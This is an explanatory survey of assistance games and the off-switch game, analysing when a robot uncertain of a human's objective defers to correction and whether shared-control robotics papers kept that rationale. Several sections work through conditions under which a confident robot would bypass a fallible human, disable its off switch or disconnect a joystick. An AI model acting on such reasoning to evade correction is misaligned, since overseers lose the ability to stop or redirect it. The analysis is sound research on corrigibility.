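# Did robotics keep the reason assistance games give for a robot to accept correction?

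## What is an assistance game, and why does uncertainty make the robot in it accept correction?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. Its two players, a human and a robot, are both scored by how well things go for the human. Only the human knows how that is measured, so the robot has to infer it from the human's actions while helping. The "robot" can be any artificial agent. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained one that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study one that stacks blocks alongside a person.

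The framework rests on two papers from the University of California, Berkeley. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined the game and worked out what the robot needs to keep track of to help well. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the same four researchers found that a robot uncertain about the objective can score higher on the measure it maximises by letting a competent human stop it. This argument is the deference rationale, and it made the framework known outside robotics. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, notes that Stuart Russell, a co-author of both papers, considers the argument an important step towards provably beneficial AI.

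Robotics can adopt the first result without the second. A robot may infer its user's goal very well and still have no reason to yield when the user objects.

### The game and its hidden objective

The framework grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which engineers also call inverse optimal control. IRL methods infer a reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is roughly optimal for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in having a robot watch people, infer their reward and maximise it. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts the inferred reward as its own ends up pursuing coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective the human's reward, whatever it turns out to be. The second, deeper flaw is that IRL treats the person as acting alone and efficiently, and someone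 who brews coffee efficiently is a poor teacher of coffee-making. A person who wanted the robot to learn would show it where the spare supplies are and explain what happens to a pot left on the hotplate.

Their replacement, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), makes both parties players in one game. Its ingredients are:

- a set of world states *s*, which both players see;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
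- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the two actions;
- a set of possible objectives, of which one, θ, is the true one, and which only the human observes;
- a single reward function of the state, both actions and θ, whose value goes to both players;
- a prior, the probabilities of each starting state and objective, which both players know;
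- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later reward count for less.

Chance first draws a starting state and a θ from the prior. At each step the players see the state, choose their actions, receive the shared reward and observe what the other did; then the world moves to its next state and the cycle repeats. (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the human move first in each round, so that the robot can respond at once.)

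*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) treats "assistance game" and "CIRL game" as synonyms. Laidlaw and colleagues trace the idea to both CIRL and the "hidden-goal" decision processes that Fern and colleagues described in 2014. Fern's group modelled the human as a part of the environment that the assistant predicts, whereas in CIRL the human is also a player, with an incentive to make the objective easy to infer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) restates Russell's version as three principles: the robot's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

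The shared reward in an assistance game gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, though the definition requires neither. A small example from the CIRL paper shows this. A human makes two office supplies, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1.00. But a robot that assumes the human is acting as if alone would infer from two staples only that θ is below one half, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human made one of each instead, the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50. The human would lose 0.02 on the first move and gain 4.1 on the second. Making one of each is the better choice for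 every θ between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas a person who ignored the robot would choose it only when θ is exactly one half. We should therefore expect the human in an assistance game to act differently than they would alone, and a robot that assumes otherwise will misread some of their actions.

### Why a belief is all the robot needs

Problems in which two actors hold different information are generally very hard to solve. Each actor's best strategy may depend on everything it has seen and on guesses about what the other has seen, and the computation needed to find that strategy can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. CIRL avoids the worst of this because the only private information in the game is the human's knowledge of θ.

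Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used that fact to turn the two-player game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one actor making a series of choices while part of the state is hidden. The actor here is an imagined coordinator who sees what both players see and gives each of them a rule. The robot's rule is an action, while the human's rule lists an action for each possible objective. The coordinator sees everything except the objective, θ. Each state in the new problem combines a world state with an objective, so the number of states is the number of world states times the number of objectives. Any pair of strategies in the original game has a counterpart in the POMDP that earns the same reward.

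It follows that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, which is the probability it gives to each possible objective. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. The past affects the future only through the current state, which the robot sees, and through what past events revealed about θ, which the belief already includes. If two different histories leave the robot in the same state with the same belief, the same action is best after both.

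The robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each objective by the chance that a human with that objective would have done what this human just did, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. To calculate that chance, the robot needs a model of how people act. The usual model is a noisily rational human, who picks better actions more often but doesn't always pick the best. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's version, the probability that a human with a given objective takes an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value under that objective and β sets how reliable the person is. When β is near zero, the person acts almost at random and the robot learns almost nothing from watching. As β grows, the person almost always chooses one of the best actions.

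An optimal pair of strategies is the best that human and robot could do if they agreed on everything before the human learned θ, which real users don't do, a limitation noted in the paper that proves the theorem. Laidlaw and colleagues instead fix a model of the human and look for the robot's best response to it, which is again a POMDP. Even that takes a lot of computation. Earlier assistance games, by their account, mostly had about ten possible objectives or fewer, while their Minecraft game has more than 10^400 possible houses, and they needed a neural network combined with a search over future moves to handle it. In one episode the resulting assistant built a wall too high, the player broke one of the surplus blocks, and the assistant removed the others. It had treated the correction as evidence about the goal, which is the behaviour the second result is meant to explain.

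Uncertainty about the objective changes what a robot does only if some later event could resolve it, such as a human deciding whether to press the off switch. If the robot will never learn anything more about θ, it can simply maximise the average objective under its current belief. The CIRL paper proves that a robot that has finished its training phase and now works alone acts as if this mean objective were certain.

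### A robot that can disable its off switch

The off-switch game responds to an older worry that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist being turned off, because it would then do worse at that goal. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2015, Soares and colleagues proposed adjusting a machine's utility function so that it would allow a shutdown but otherwise behave the same. They found that at best they could make it indifferent to being shut down. They called a machine corrigible if it lets people modify it or turn it off, which is the sense used here. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the word more broadly, to mean that the human can steer the robot to any goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a robot with a positive reason to leave its off switch alone.

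Their game has one round. The robot has some action in mind whose value to the human, U, it does not know. The human does know it. The robot moves first and has three choices:

1. It can act at once, going past the human. Disabling the switch is one way to do so. The result is worth U.
2. It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0.
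3. It can switch itself off, for 0.

The first choice is the option to bypass the human. A robot without this option would defer whatever it believed, so there would be nothing to explain.

For example, a robot might have an action worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average, or 2 when p = 0.6. Switching off is worth 0, so a robot with only these two options would act. Suppose it can also wait for a human who never makes a mistake. Six times in ten the action is good, so the human allows it and the pair gain 10. The other four times the human blocks it and they gain nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 6 on average, which is 4 more than acting at once, because the human blocks the action only when it would do harm.

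Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this to any belief. A human is rational here if she lets the action through when U is zero or more and blocks it otherwise. With a rational human, waiting is never worse than the robot's best alternative, and it is strictly better if the robot gives some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad. The advantage of waiting, written Δ in the paper, is the smaller of two quantities: the chance that the action is good times its average benefit when good, and the chance that it is bad times its average harm when bad. In the example these are 6 and 4, so the advantage is 4, as calculated above.

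The theorem holds however confident the robot is, but the incentive to ask shrinks as confidence grows. Neth illustrates this with a case adapted from Russell, in which an assistant decides whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. If the assistant considers all values from −40 to 60 equally likely for the hotel, booking outright is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18, a gain of 8. If the range is −10 to 90, so that the assistant is 90 per cent sure the user would approve, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5, a gain of only 0.5.

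Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to a classic theorem in decision theory, that free information can never make a rational chooser worse off in expectation. The comparison helps explain why the argument works, but it is not exact. A robot that waits gains information but also gives up the decision, because it cannot go ahead once the human says no. This makes no difference if the human is always right.

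### What happens when the human makes mistakes

Suppose first that the human's choice has nothing to do with U, so she approves with some fixed probability q whatever the action is worth. Waiting is then worth q times the average value of acting, plus (1 − q) times zero, the value of switching off. This is a weighted average of the two values, so it can't exceed the larger one. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, waiting is worth 1, while acting is worth 2. The robot in such a model has no reason to protect its off switch. Waiting is worthwhile when the human is more likely to switch the robot off if the action is bad, and a model that treats human interventions as random interruptions removes that correlation.

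Real people are less reliable than the flawless judge but more reliable than the coin. Suppose the human errs at rate e, so that she blocks a good action or approves a bad one with probability e. Waiting is then worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e, which simplifies to 10(p − e). If p is one half or more, the robot's best alternative is to act at once, which is worth 20p − 10. Waiting is worth more only if e is smaller than 1 − p, the probability that acting alone turns out wrong. So the robot waits when the human is less likely to err than it is.

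| Probability p that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs one time in ten | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 0.05 |

When p = 0.95 and the human errs one time in ten, the robot bypasses her, because her expected reward is 9 if it acts and 8.5 if it waits. By the robot's own belief, her veto would more often block an action she wants than prevent one she doesn't want. A robot that is certain the action is good can only lose by waiting for someone who might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when a robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational.

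The threshold holds only when a good action gains as much as a bad one loses. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) give a formula for the value of waiting that covers any belief and any pattern of human error. It is the chance of a good action, times the chance that the human approves it, times its average gain, minus the corresponding product for bad actions that the human wrongly approves. If the loss in the bottom row of the table rises from 10 to 100 and nothing else changes, the value of acting at once falls to 4.5 and the value of waiting falls only to 8.05, so the robot that bypassed the human now asks her. Unequal stakes can also make a robot less willing to ask. Neth's confident hotel assistant expects a large benefit if it is right and a small annoyance if it is wrong, and it stops asking once the chance of a misleading answer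 passes about 1.2 per cent. All these quantities come from the robot's own belief, so a designer who gets the prior wrong can also get the deference wrong.

A fixed error rate is also a crude model of human error, since people rarely make their worst mistakes when the most is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a noisily rational human who approves the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a noisier person, the reverse of the convention above. She is less likely to err when the stakes are higher. If β is set so that she errs 10 per cent of the time when the stakes are 10, she errs about 45 per cent of the time when they are 1.

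With this human, and on the further assumption that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution, the bell curve, the incentive to wait splits into two parts:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here μ is the mean of the robot's belief and σ² is its variance. The function π(U) is the probability that the human approves an action of value U, and π′ is its slope, so E[π′(U)] measures how strongly, on average, her approval responds to the action's value. C is the event that she corrects the robot by overriding what it would have done on its own best guess. The expected value of waiting is E[π(U) · U]. For a normally distributed U, a standard identity splits this into μ · E[π(U)] plus σ² · E[π′(U)]. Subtracting what the robot would get without asking, which is μ if μ is positive and 0 otherwise, gives the formula.

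The formula's second term is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections struck at random, without regard to value. The first term is what it regains because corrections do depend on value. That term is close to zero if either of its factors is. If the robot is nearly certain, σ² is close to zero. If the human decides by tossing a coin, the slope is zero and the formula reduces to the result about lightning. The slope is also near zero for a human who says yes almost whatever happens, but in her case asking is nearly pointless because the robot can already predict the answer.

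The paper gives the example of an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, so its variance is low, and the toddler understands little about driving, so responsiveness is low too. The paper says it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, and it is hard to disagree. But the example also shows that the incentive to defer is conditional. On this theory, a sufficiently confident machine will have little reason to defer even to an adult.

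Wängberg and colleagues object that normal beliefs and this kind of human noise are often unnatural assumptions, so they worked out the general case. The split into exactly these two terms is specific to normal beliefs, but the pattern behind it is more general. In the two-valued example, where the belief is far from normal, raising p from 0.6 to 0.95 lifts the mean from 2 to 9 and cuts the variance from 96 to 19, and the robot goes from asking the fallible human to bypassing her. Benavoli and colleagues find a similar result in a different set-up, where the robot learns the human's utility (for example, how much butter she likes in a risotto) from a record of her choices, which are sometimes inconsistent. There too, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility.

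### What extra uncertainty costs

If doubt makes a robot defer, a designer might want to make it more doubtful than the evidence warrants. To examine this option, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine, in the same paper, a designer who sells robots to customers whose tastes vary. The designer knows the spread of tastes in the market, and each robot gets a noisy reading of what its own customer thinks of the action. To keep the robot doubtful, the designer could program it to treat that reading as less reliable than it is.

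Making the robot more uncertain increases its incentive to wait for the human. But the robot delivers the most value when its uncertainty is exactly what Bayes' rule gives from undistorted evidence, and any doubt beyond that reduces the value. The human can veto a bad proposal, but her veto doesn't supply a good one, and a robot that has discarded some of what it knew will propose the wrong thing more often.

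The loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. A toy calculation of the value side alone shows why. Suppose exactly one available action is worth +10 and the rest are worth −10. The customer gives a hint that picks out the good action six times in ten, and never errs when approving or rejecting what the robot proposes. A robot that follows the hint and then waits for approval delivers 6 on average. A robot that ignores the hint but still waits for approval delivers 5 on average with two actions, and only 1 with ten. The authors conclude that incentives for oversight will probably be harder to create as a machine's decisions become more complex. They did not test a physical robot, but an arm that can move in any direction at any moment has a very large set of actions, so the trade-off would probably be severe there.

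*The Off-Switch Game* also notes a limitation that matters for any robot that watches its user. In the game, the human's decision about the switch is the only source of information about the objective. A robot with another source may do better to disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide for itself. Later work has added further conditions for the robot to defer, including that it loses nothing by asking and that the human can see what it sees (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*). But the original limitation already applies to a robot that reads its user's joystick from the first second. The joystick is another source of information about the objective, and every informative reading tends to shrink the uncertainty that gave the robot a reason to wait.

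## What must a robotics paper contain to keep that reasoning?

A robot does not need to be uncertain about anything to stop when its user objects. An emergency stop that cuts power to the motors works on any robot, regardless of its software. Whether a robotics paper keeps the reasoning from assistance games therefore depends on why its robot yields.

The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gives us a test with four conditions:

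1. The robot's payoff is the human's payoff.
2. The robot's belief leaves open that the action it plans is bad for the human, meaning worse than stopping.
3. The robot treats a correction as evidence about the objective.
4. The robot has a bypass option, and declines it because the other three conditions hold.

The reason to wait disappears if any of these is missing. In the earlier example, the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and the human never errs, so waiting is worth 6 and acting at once is worth 2. If the robot instead earns 10 for completing the action whatever the human thinks of it, acting at once is worth 10 and waiting only 6, because she will block the action four times in ten. As the previous section showed, acting also wins if the robot is certain that the action is good and the human might err, or if it treats her veto as random. A robot that cannot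 bypass the human has no choice between waiting and acting.

A robot can also start out uncertain about what its owner wants and wrongly lose that uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), describes a coffee robot that learns to correct the mistakes its owner makes when she orders while sleepy. She sometimes orders a lighter drink to stay within a weekly calorie budget, but the robot's model leaves out the budget. The robot comes to treat these orders as mistakes and makes only high-calorie drinks. It still serves her payoff as well as it can and learns from every order, but it no longer considers that she might want the lighter drink she ordered.

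To meet the condition about evidence, a robot must expect a correction, such as a push, to be informative while it is still choosing whether to allow it. Updating its belief afterward does not by itself give the robot a reason to allow the push.

The ways a robot can bypass correction are often less obvious than disabling an off switch. An arm might stiffen against a push, give the joystick too little weight to change its path, or finish a movement before the user can react. If a robot could do these things and doesn't, we can test why by making it certain of the objective while keeping the human just as fallible. If the robot deferred because it was uncertain about the objective, it should now defer less or not at all. If it yields exactly as before, its deference has another cause.

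A simulation in the thesis shows this kind of deference over many rounds. A person and a robot face several slot machines with unknown payouts, and only the person sees what each pull pays. In each round the robot either pulls an arm itself or lets her choose and learns from her choice. When the person is still learning, the trained robot first pulls various arms to give her experience, then lets her choose so that it can gain information, and takes over for the remaining rounds once it has enough. She isn't correcting anything in this game, and no physical robot took part.

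### What can pass for the rationale

Goal inference is the easiest thing to mistake for that reasoning. *Assistron* (2026) describes a robot that moves objects into an arrangement shown in an image. The robot doesn't know the target arrangement, so it must infer the user's intent from spoken commands and joystick input. Its assistance halved the time users spent actively controlling it, compared with the joystick alone. A robot can provide this benefit whether or not it has any reason to accept an objection.

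A robot that infers goals may not defer even when it is very unsure of them. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two ways for an assistant to act on uncertain goals in a puzzle game with doors, keys and gems. The first chooses the action with the lowest average cost across the possible goals. It acts confidently even when its uncertainty about the goal is high, and it doesn't account for what the assistant might learn by pausing. The second picks a goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and follows the plan for that goal. In the one problem where the system inferred the wrong goals, averaging failed, while the random method sometimes helped. Averaging is safer when the best plan for the most likely goal would put another likely goal out of reach, but an assistant can keep options open in this way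 without ever letting the human decide.

Learning from corrections comes closer to keeping the rationale. A robot arm might carry a full mug high above a table until its owner pushes the arm down. It infers that she prefers mugs to travel low, and it carries the next one lower. The arm treats her push as evidence about the objective, but that doesn't explain why she was able to push it. If the engineers built joints that always give way, the arm had no decision to make. The example would keep the rationale if the arm could have stiffened its joints but left them loose because a push would be informative.

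The last resemblance is an override that designers build into the hardware or the arbitration rule. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) gives a robot four moves much like those in the off-switch game: execute an action, suggest it, request authorisation for it, or do nothing. If the robot suggests crossing a bridge, the human can accept or reject the suggestion. A fixed function determines the outcome from both parties' moves, the current level of autonomy and the human's attention. If her attention is low, the suggestion may go unheeded and trigger a fallback.

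The robot in this model can have both a bypass option and a way to ask, and its planner chooses between them by expected reward. But Shekhar and colleagues give the human and the robot separate reward functions, and the planner's state includes no hidden objective. The robot may ask because asking leads to a better outcome under the rules, but the answer cannot resolve doubt about the human's objective, because the model doesn't represent any. Their aim was to make such rules explicit and reusable, which helps a designer who wants to guarantee an approval step.

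### Did robotics have anything to narrow?

The claim that robotics narrowed assistance games assumes that the framework originally included a reason for robots to accept correction. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL), in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the framework, only partly supports that assumption. It opens with Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that if we use "a mechanical agency with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively", we had better be sure that we gave it the right purpose. The CIRL paper is about how to get the purpose right, while keeping interference possible is the subject of *The Off-Switch Game*.

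The main text of the CIRL paper does not analyze shutdown. It has no off switch and no robot that might resist a correction. Its theorems concern the reduction to a POMDP, the robot's behaviour once learning has ended, and the human's incentive to teach. The closest it comes to correction is a remark that a robot might try making coffee under human guidance. The paper lists self-driving cars, personal assistants and human–robot interaction as applications, and its conclusion recommends CIRL as a framework for designing human–robot interaction algorithms.

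Their experiment supports the same conclusion. A simulated human steers a robot across a grid while the robot watches, and the robot then starts from a random square and works alone. The experiment compared two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn objectives. An "expert" demonstration maximises reward as if no robot were watching, which can mean going straight to the best square and staying there. An instructive one gives up some reward to show the robot more, for instance by also visiting a second good area. The robot did significantly better after instructive demonstrations. During the robot's half of the game, the human's only move is to do nothing, so she can't stop the robot if it has learned the wrong objective.

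NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, published four anonymous reviews with the CIRL paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and none of them mentioned shutdown or human correction. One reviewer described CIRL as a model "for learning from demonstration problems" and asked for experiments with real data. Another liked it as a general framework but found the theory straightforward. A third wanted more motivation and suggested explaining the story of King Midas, which the paper uses to illustrate a badly chosen objective. Four machine-learning reviewers don't represent robotics, but their reports show that a careful reader could finish the paper without noticing that it offers a reason for robots to accept correction.

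Helping someone whose goal is hidden was also an established problem by then. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007), a conference paper, treated the user's goal as the hidden state of a POMDP. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) studied the model under the name hidden-goal Markov decision process. A longer journal article with the 2007 title (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) reports tests in two game-like environments with human participants and in a program that predicts which computer folder a user wants.

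In the hidden-goal model, the user and the assistant take turns. The assistant scores outcomes from the user's point of view, updates its belief about the goal after each of her actions, and may choose to do nothing. On paper, this nearly passes the four-condition test, since an uncertain assistant could wait to see what she does. But Fern and colleagues use practical methods that do little or no planning to gather information, arguing that users often reveal their goals quickly anyway. They say the assistant could ask questions, but their experiments didn't include any.

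They also analyse a restricted version in which unhelpful help does no harm. The assistant might open a door or offer a shortcut to a folder, and the user can ignore it if it is wrong. A simple rule is to offer the action that is acceptable under the largest share of the remaining goals, weighted by their prior probability. Each refusal then removes at least half of the remaining probability. If the offered action was acceptable under at least half, the refusal rules those goals out. If no action was acceptable under as much as half, then whatever the user did instead is acceptable under less than half, and only those goals remain. With 16 equally likely goals, the user can refuse at most four times. The assistant treats refusals as evidence, but its proposals can't harm the user and it can't force them on her, so it never has to decide whether to defer to her.

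*The Off-Switch Game* credits this earlier work with the idea of a cooperative objective. The rationale for deference requires a human whose choice depends on whether the action is good. Fern's users meet that requirement because they act according to their goals, even though they are not players in a game. Replacing the game with a POMDP therefore doesn't by itself remove the rationale from a robotics paper.

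Researchers who adopted goal inference and teaching from the CIRL paper kept most of its content. The criticism that they narrowed the original work is stronger when their work is compared with *The Off-Switch Game*, where Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formulate the shutdown problem as a CIRL game and argue that CIRL "naturally leads to corrigible incentives". That holds for games in which the robot can choose whether to let itself be stopped. But the CIRL definition lets the modeller choose which actions are available. If the human has no way to stop the robot, or the robot has no way to prevent it, the game is still a valid assistance game, but the robot never decides whether to defer.

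### Who took the framework into robotics, and which papers to read

Both results came from a group with strong ties to robotics. Hadfield-Menell's thesis was jointly supervised by Russell and Anca Dragan, a specialist in human–robot interaction, whom he thanks for her practical insight into that field. His listed collaborators include Jaime Fernández Fisac and Siddhartha Srinivasa, who had worked with Dragan on arbitrating between a user's commands and a robot's predictions. Later shared-control papers, such as *Flip Co-op* (2025), cite work Dragan co-wrote on learning a robot's objective from physical corrections.

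The thesis includes both the incentive to accept oversight and the CIRL game, but its review of related work has separate headings for "Corrigible Systems" and "Intent Inference For Assistance", and robots that help a person steer come under the second. Hadfield-Menell still connects the two topics. He points out that the off-switch analysis treats the robot's uncertainty in the abstract, whereas a working robot would have to learn about the objective from the human's behaviour. How it learns, he adds, affects its obedience.

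Fernández Fisac, now at Princeton, has also written about both topics. He and Lazarski present assistance games as a formal account of human–robot collaboration, and they call corrigibility, by which they mean steerability, a key requirement for long-term safety. So when one of these researchers leaves the deference rationale out of a paper, it is probably not because they don't know about it. They may have judged that the task didn't need it, or that it was too hard to compute.

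Nobody appears to have counted how many robotics papers that use assistance games keep the rationale, so any verdict has to rest on a close reading of particular papers. The papers selected here include work by this group and its co-authors, along with other papers on shared control and assistance that bear on at least one of the four conditions. Because they aren't a random sample, we can't use them to estimate what share of the field keeps the rationale. The selection over-represents people who knew the argument, which probably makes the rationale look more common than it is, but it could easily miss a paper that uses the same reasoning under another name, such as the value of asking a question. We can also learn little from it about commercial robots, whose makers rarely publish their control software.

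## Do shared-control robots yield to the user because they are uncertain?

In shared control, a person and a robot jointly steer one machine, such as a robot arm that helps a disabled user eat. The user can object at any moment by pushing the joystick the other way, so shared control is a natural place to look for the assistance-game reason to accept correction. Many of these robots yield more when they are less sure of the user's goal, because a designer wrote that rule. No robot in the papers examined works out that it would serve the user better by letting her correct it.

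### How arbitration treats an objection

Engineers call the rule that divides control between user and robot arbitration. A common form is a weighted average:

u = (1 − α)u_H + αu_R

Here u_H is the user's command, u_R is the robot's, and u is the command the machine carries out. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the robot's share. Some papers use α for the user's share instead, so the figures below are all converted to the robot's. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa set out this scheme in 2013 as policy blending. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a predict-then-act method. The robot predicts a single goal and then helps the user reach it, and α grows with the robot's confidence in the prediction.

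Suppose the robot wrongly concludes that the user wants the cup on the right, and α is 0.8. The robot commands full speed to the right, +1, and the user pushes the joystick fully to the left, −1. The result is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6, so the arm keeps moving right at 60 per cent of full speed. If she lets go, the arm moves right at 80 per cent. When the robot commands full speed, she can stop the arm with the joystick only if α is one half or less.

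She can also win by changing the robot's belief. Suppose the robot gives the right-hand cup a probability of 95 per cent, and each push to the left is three times as likely if she wants the left-hand cup as if she wants the right-hand one. Her first push lowers the probability to 86 per cent, the second to 68 and the third to 41, so the robot favours the wrong cup until the third push. If it updates twice a second, the three pushes take a second and a half. If the robot started at 99.9 per cent, she would need seven pushes. If it were completely certain, no number of pushes would change its belief.

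*Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) found that people can learn to work around wrong assistance. Aronson and Short put a robot arm in a public walkway and invited passers-by to pick up cups of candy with it. The assistance pulled the arm toward three points around the cups, never toward the cups themselves. In the first four trials, α was 0.5, and the 30 participants grasped a cup in 42 of 120 attempts. Those who had succeeded at most once then got an easier setting, with α at 0.2 and the arm at half speed, and succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. Those who had succeeded at least three times got a harder setting, with α at 0.8 and a faster arm, and succeeded in 10 of 20.

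These rates don't isolate the effect of α, because the researchers assigned the settings based on earlier success and also changed the speed. But they show that people can sometimes achieve their own goal even at 0.8. They probably found positions where the pull was weak or useful, since several participants described steadying the arm above a cup before lowering it. They couldn't have overpowered a full-strength pull in the opposite direction. The robot never accepted their goal, because the cups were not on its list. The people did all the adapting, and their successful grasps in the first four trials took 30 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds at the easier setting.

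How much the robot yields also depends on how the designer defines confidence. In the blending method Javdani and colleagues tested, confidence is 1 − d/D, where d is the distance from the hand to the nearest target and D is a cut-off beyond which confidence is zero. The robot's share of control therefore rises as the hand nears any target, even if the user is only passing it on the way to another.

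Blending passes one check from the previous section. If we make the robot certain of the goal, it yields less, as a robot with the deference rationale would. But uncertainty causes the yielding here only because the designer built that link into the formula for α. The robot doesn't compare what would happen at different values of α, and no payoff of its own depends on the choice. A designer could reverse the formula, so that a confident robot yielded more, without conflicting with the robot's objective.

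Designers can also leave uncertainty out. *A System for Human-Robot Teaming through End-User Programming and Shared Autonomy* (Hagenow, Senft and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that sands aircraft parts while a skilled worker watches. It executes the planned command plus any correction the worker adds, for example to press harder or to reverse. That sum doesn't include a belief about what the worker wants, so her corrections have the same effect however good the plan is.

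### Planning as if the answer will come anyway

A robot that plans under uncertainty comes closer to the assistance-game reason for accepting correction than one that follows a blending formula. Javdani and colleagues built such a robot because predict-then-act methods often give no help until the task is nearly over. When they tested blending on a feeding task, the robot gave no assistance for 69 per cent of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to start. But a robot can often help before it knows the goal. With three bites of food on a plate, turning the fork face down and moving it toward the plate helps whichever bite the user wants.

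They modelled the problem as a POMDP in which the user's goal is the hidden state. They cite Fern and Tadepalli's hidden-goal model as a precedent, but do not cite the assistance-game papers. At each step the robot observes the user's joystick command, updates its belief about the goal and adds a movement of its own. It tries to minimise the expected cost of reaching the goal, using the same cost function that it attributes to the user.

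Solving such a problem exactly is intractable when positions and movements are continuous, so the robot uses an approximation called hindsight optimization. For each possible goal *g*, it calculates V_g(x), the cost of finishing the task from the current position *x* if *g* were known to be the goal. It then averages these costs using its belief *b*:

V_HS(b) = Σ b(g) · V_g(x)

The robot scores each available movement by averaging its cost under each goal. A full solution would look for the best plan the robot could follow while still uncertain about the goal. Hindsight optimization instead plans separately for each goal, in effect assuming that the robot will know the goal after its next step, whatever that step is. The estimated cost is therefore never higher than the true cost.

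This assumption has a strange effect on the value of the user's input. Take the action from the off-switch example, worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Suppose the robot can act now, hold still for one step, or disconnect the joystick and then hold still. Suppose also that the user's next command, if it arrives, will show whether the action is good. A toy calculation gives these values:

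| Choice | Value under hindsight optimization | Value under full planning |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 2 | 2 |
| Hold with the joystick connected | 6 | 6 |
| Disconnect the joystick, then hold | 6 | 2 |

Both planners keep the robot still rather than risk a dangerous act, so hindsight optimization can produce caution. But only the full planner has a reason to keep the joystick connected. It accounts for the fact that, without the user's command, the robot will be just as uncertain at the next step, when the best it can do is take an action worth 2. The hindsight planner assumes that the uncertainty will be resolved by then either way, so it would disconnect the joystick for even a tiny benefit, such as 0.1 for a smoother motion. The robot would then remain as uncertain as before, and the planner would again assume that the answer will arrive one step later.

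The off-switch argument depends on the robot expecting to learn from the human's intervention. A hindsight planner also expects to learn, but not from the user specifically, so it has no reason to protect the user's ability to correct it.

The arm that Javdani and colleagues built could not disconnect its joystick, so this choice never arose. But in their experiments, the planner left out future corrections, calculating costs as if the user would stop giving commands and the robot would finish alone. They chose this simplification to avoid relying on a model of the user's future behaviour, which could be wrong.

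The designers protected the user's input themselves by making the robot update its belief about the user's goal only from the joystick, not from the arm's actual motion. Otherwise the robot would move toward a likely goal, treat that motion as evidence for the goal, and grow more and more confident in its own guess.

They also had good reasons for the approximation. It let the robot update its assistance 50 times a second, which made the arm feel responsive. A planner that seeks information might steer the arm to wherever the user's next command would best distinguish the goals, and earlier research suggested that people get frustrated when a system treats them as a source of answers. In shared control the user gives commands constantly anyway, so the robot usually learns the goal without seeking it.

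### What the experiments show about control

Javdani and colleagues tested hindsight optimization in three studies. In the first, ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup, once with blending and once with hindsight optimization. They were faster with hindsight optimization and moved the joysticks less. But they felt more in control with blending and tended to prefer it, though not statistically significantly. One participant admitted that the new method was faster but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". Those who preferred blending had often pushed against the assistance.

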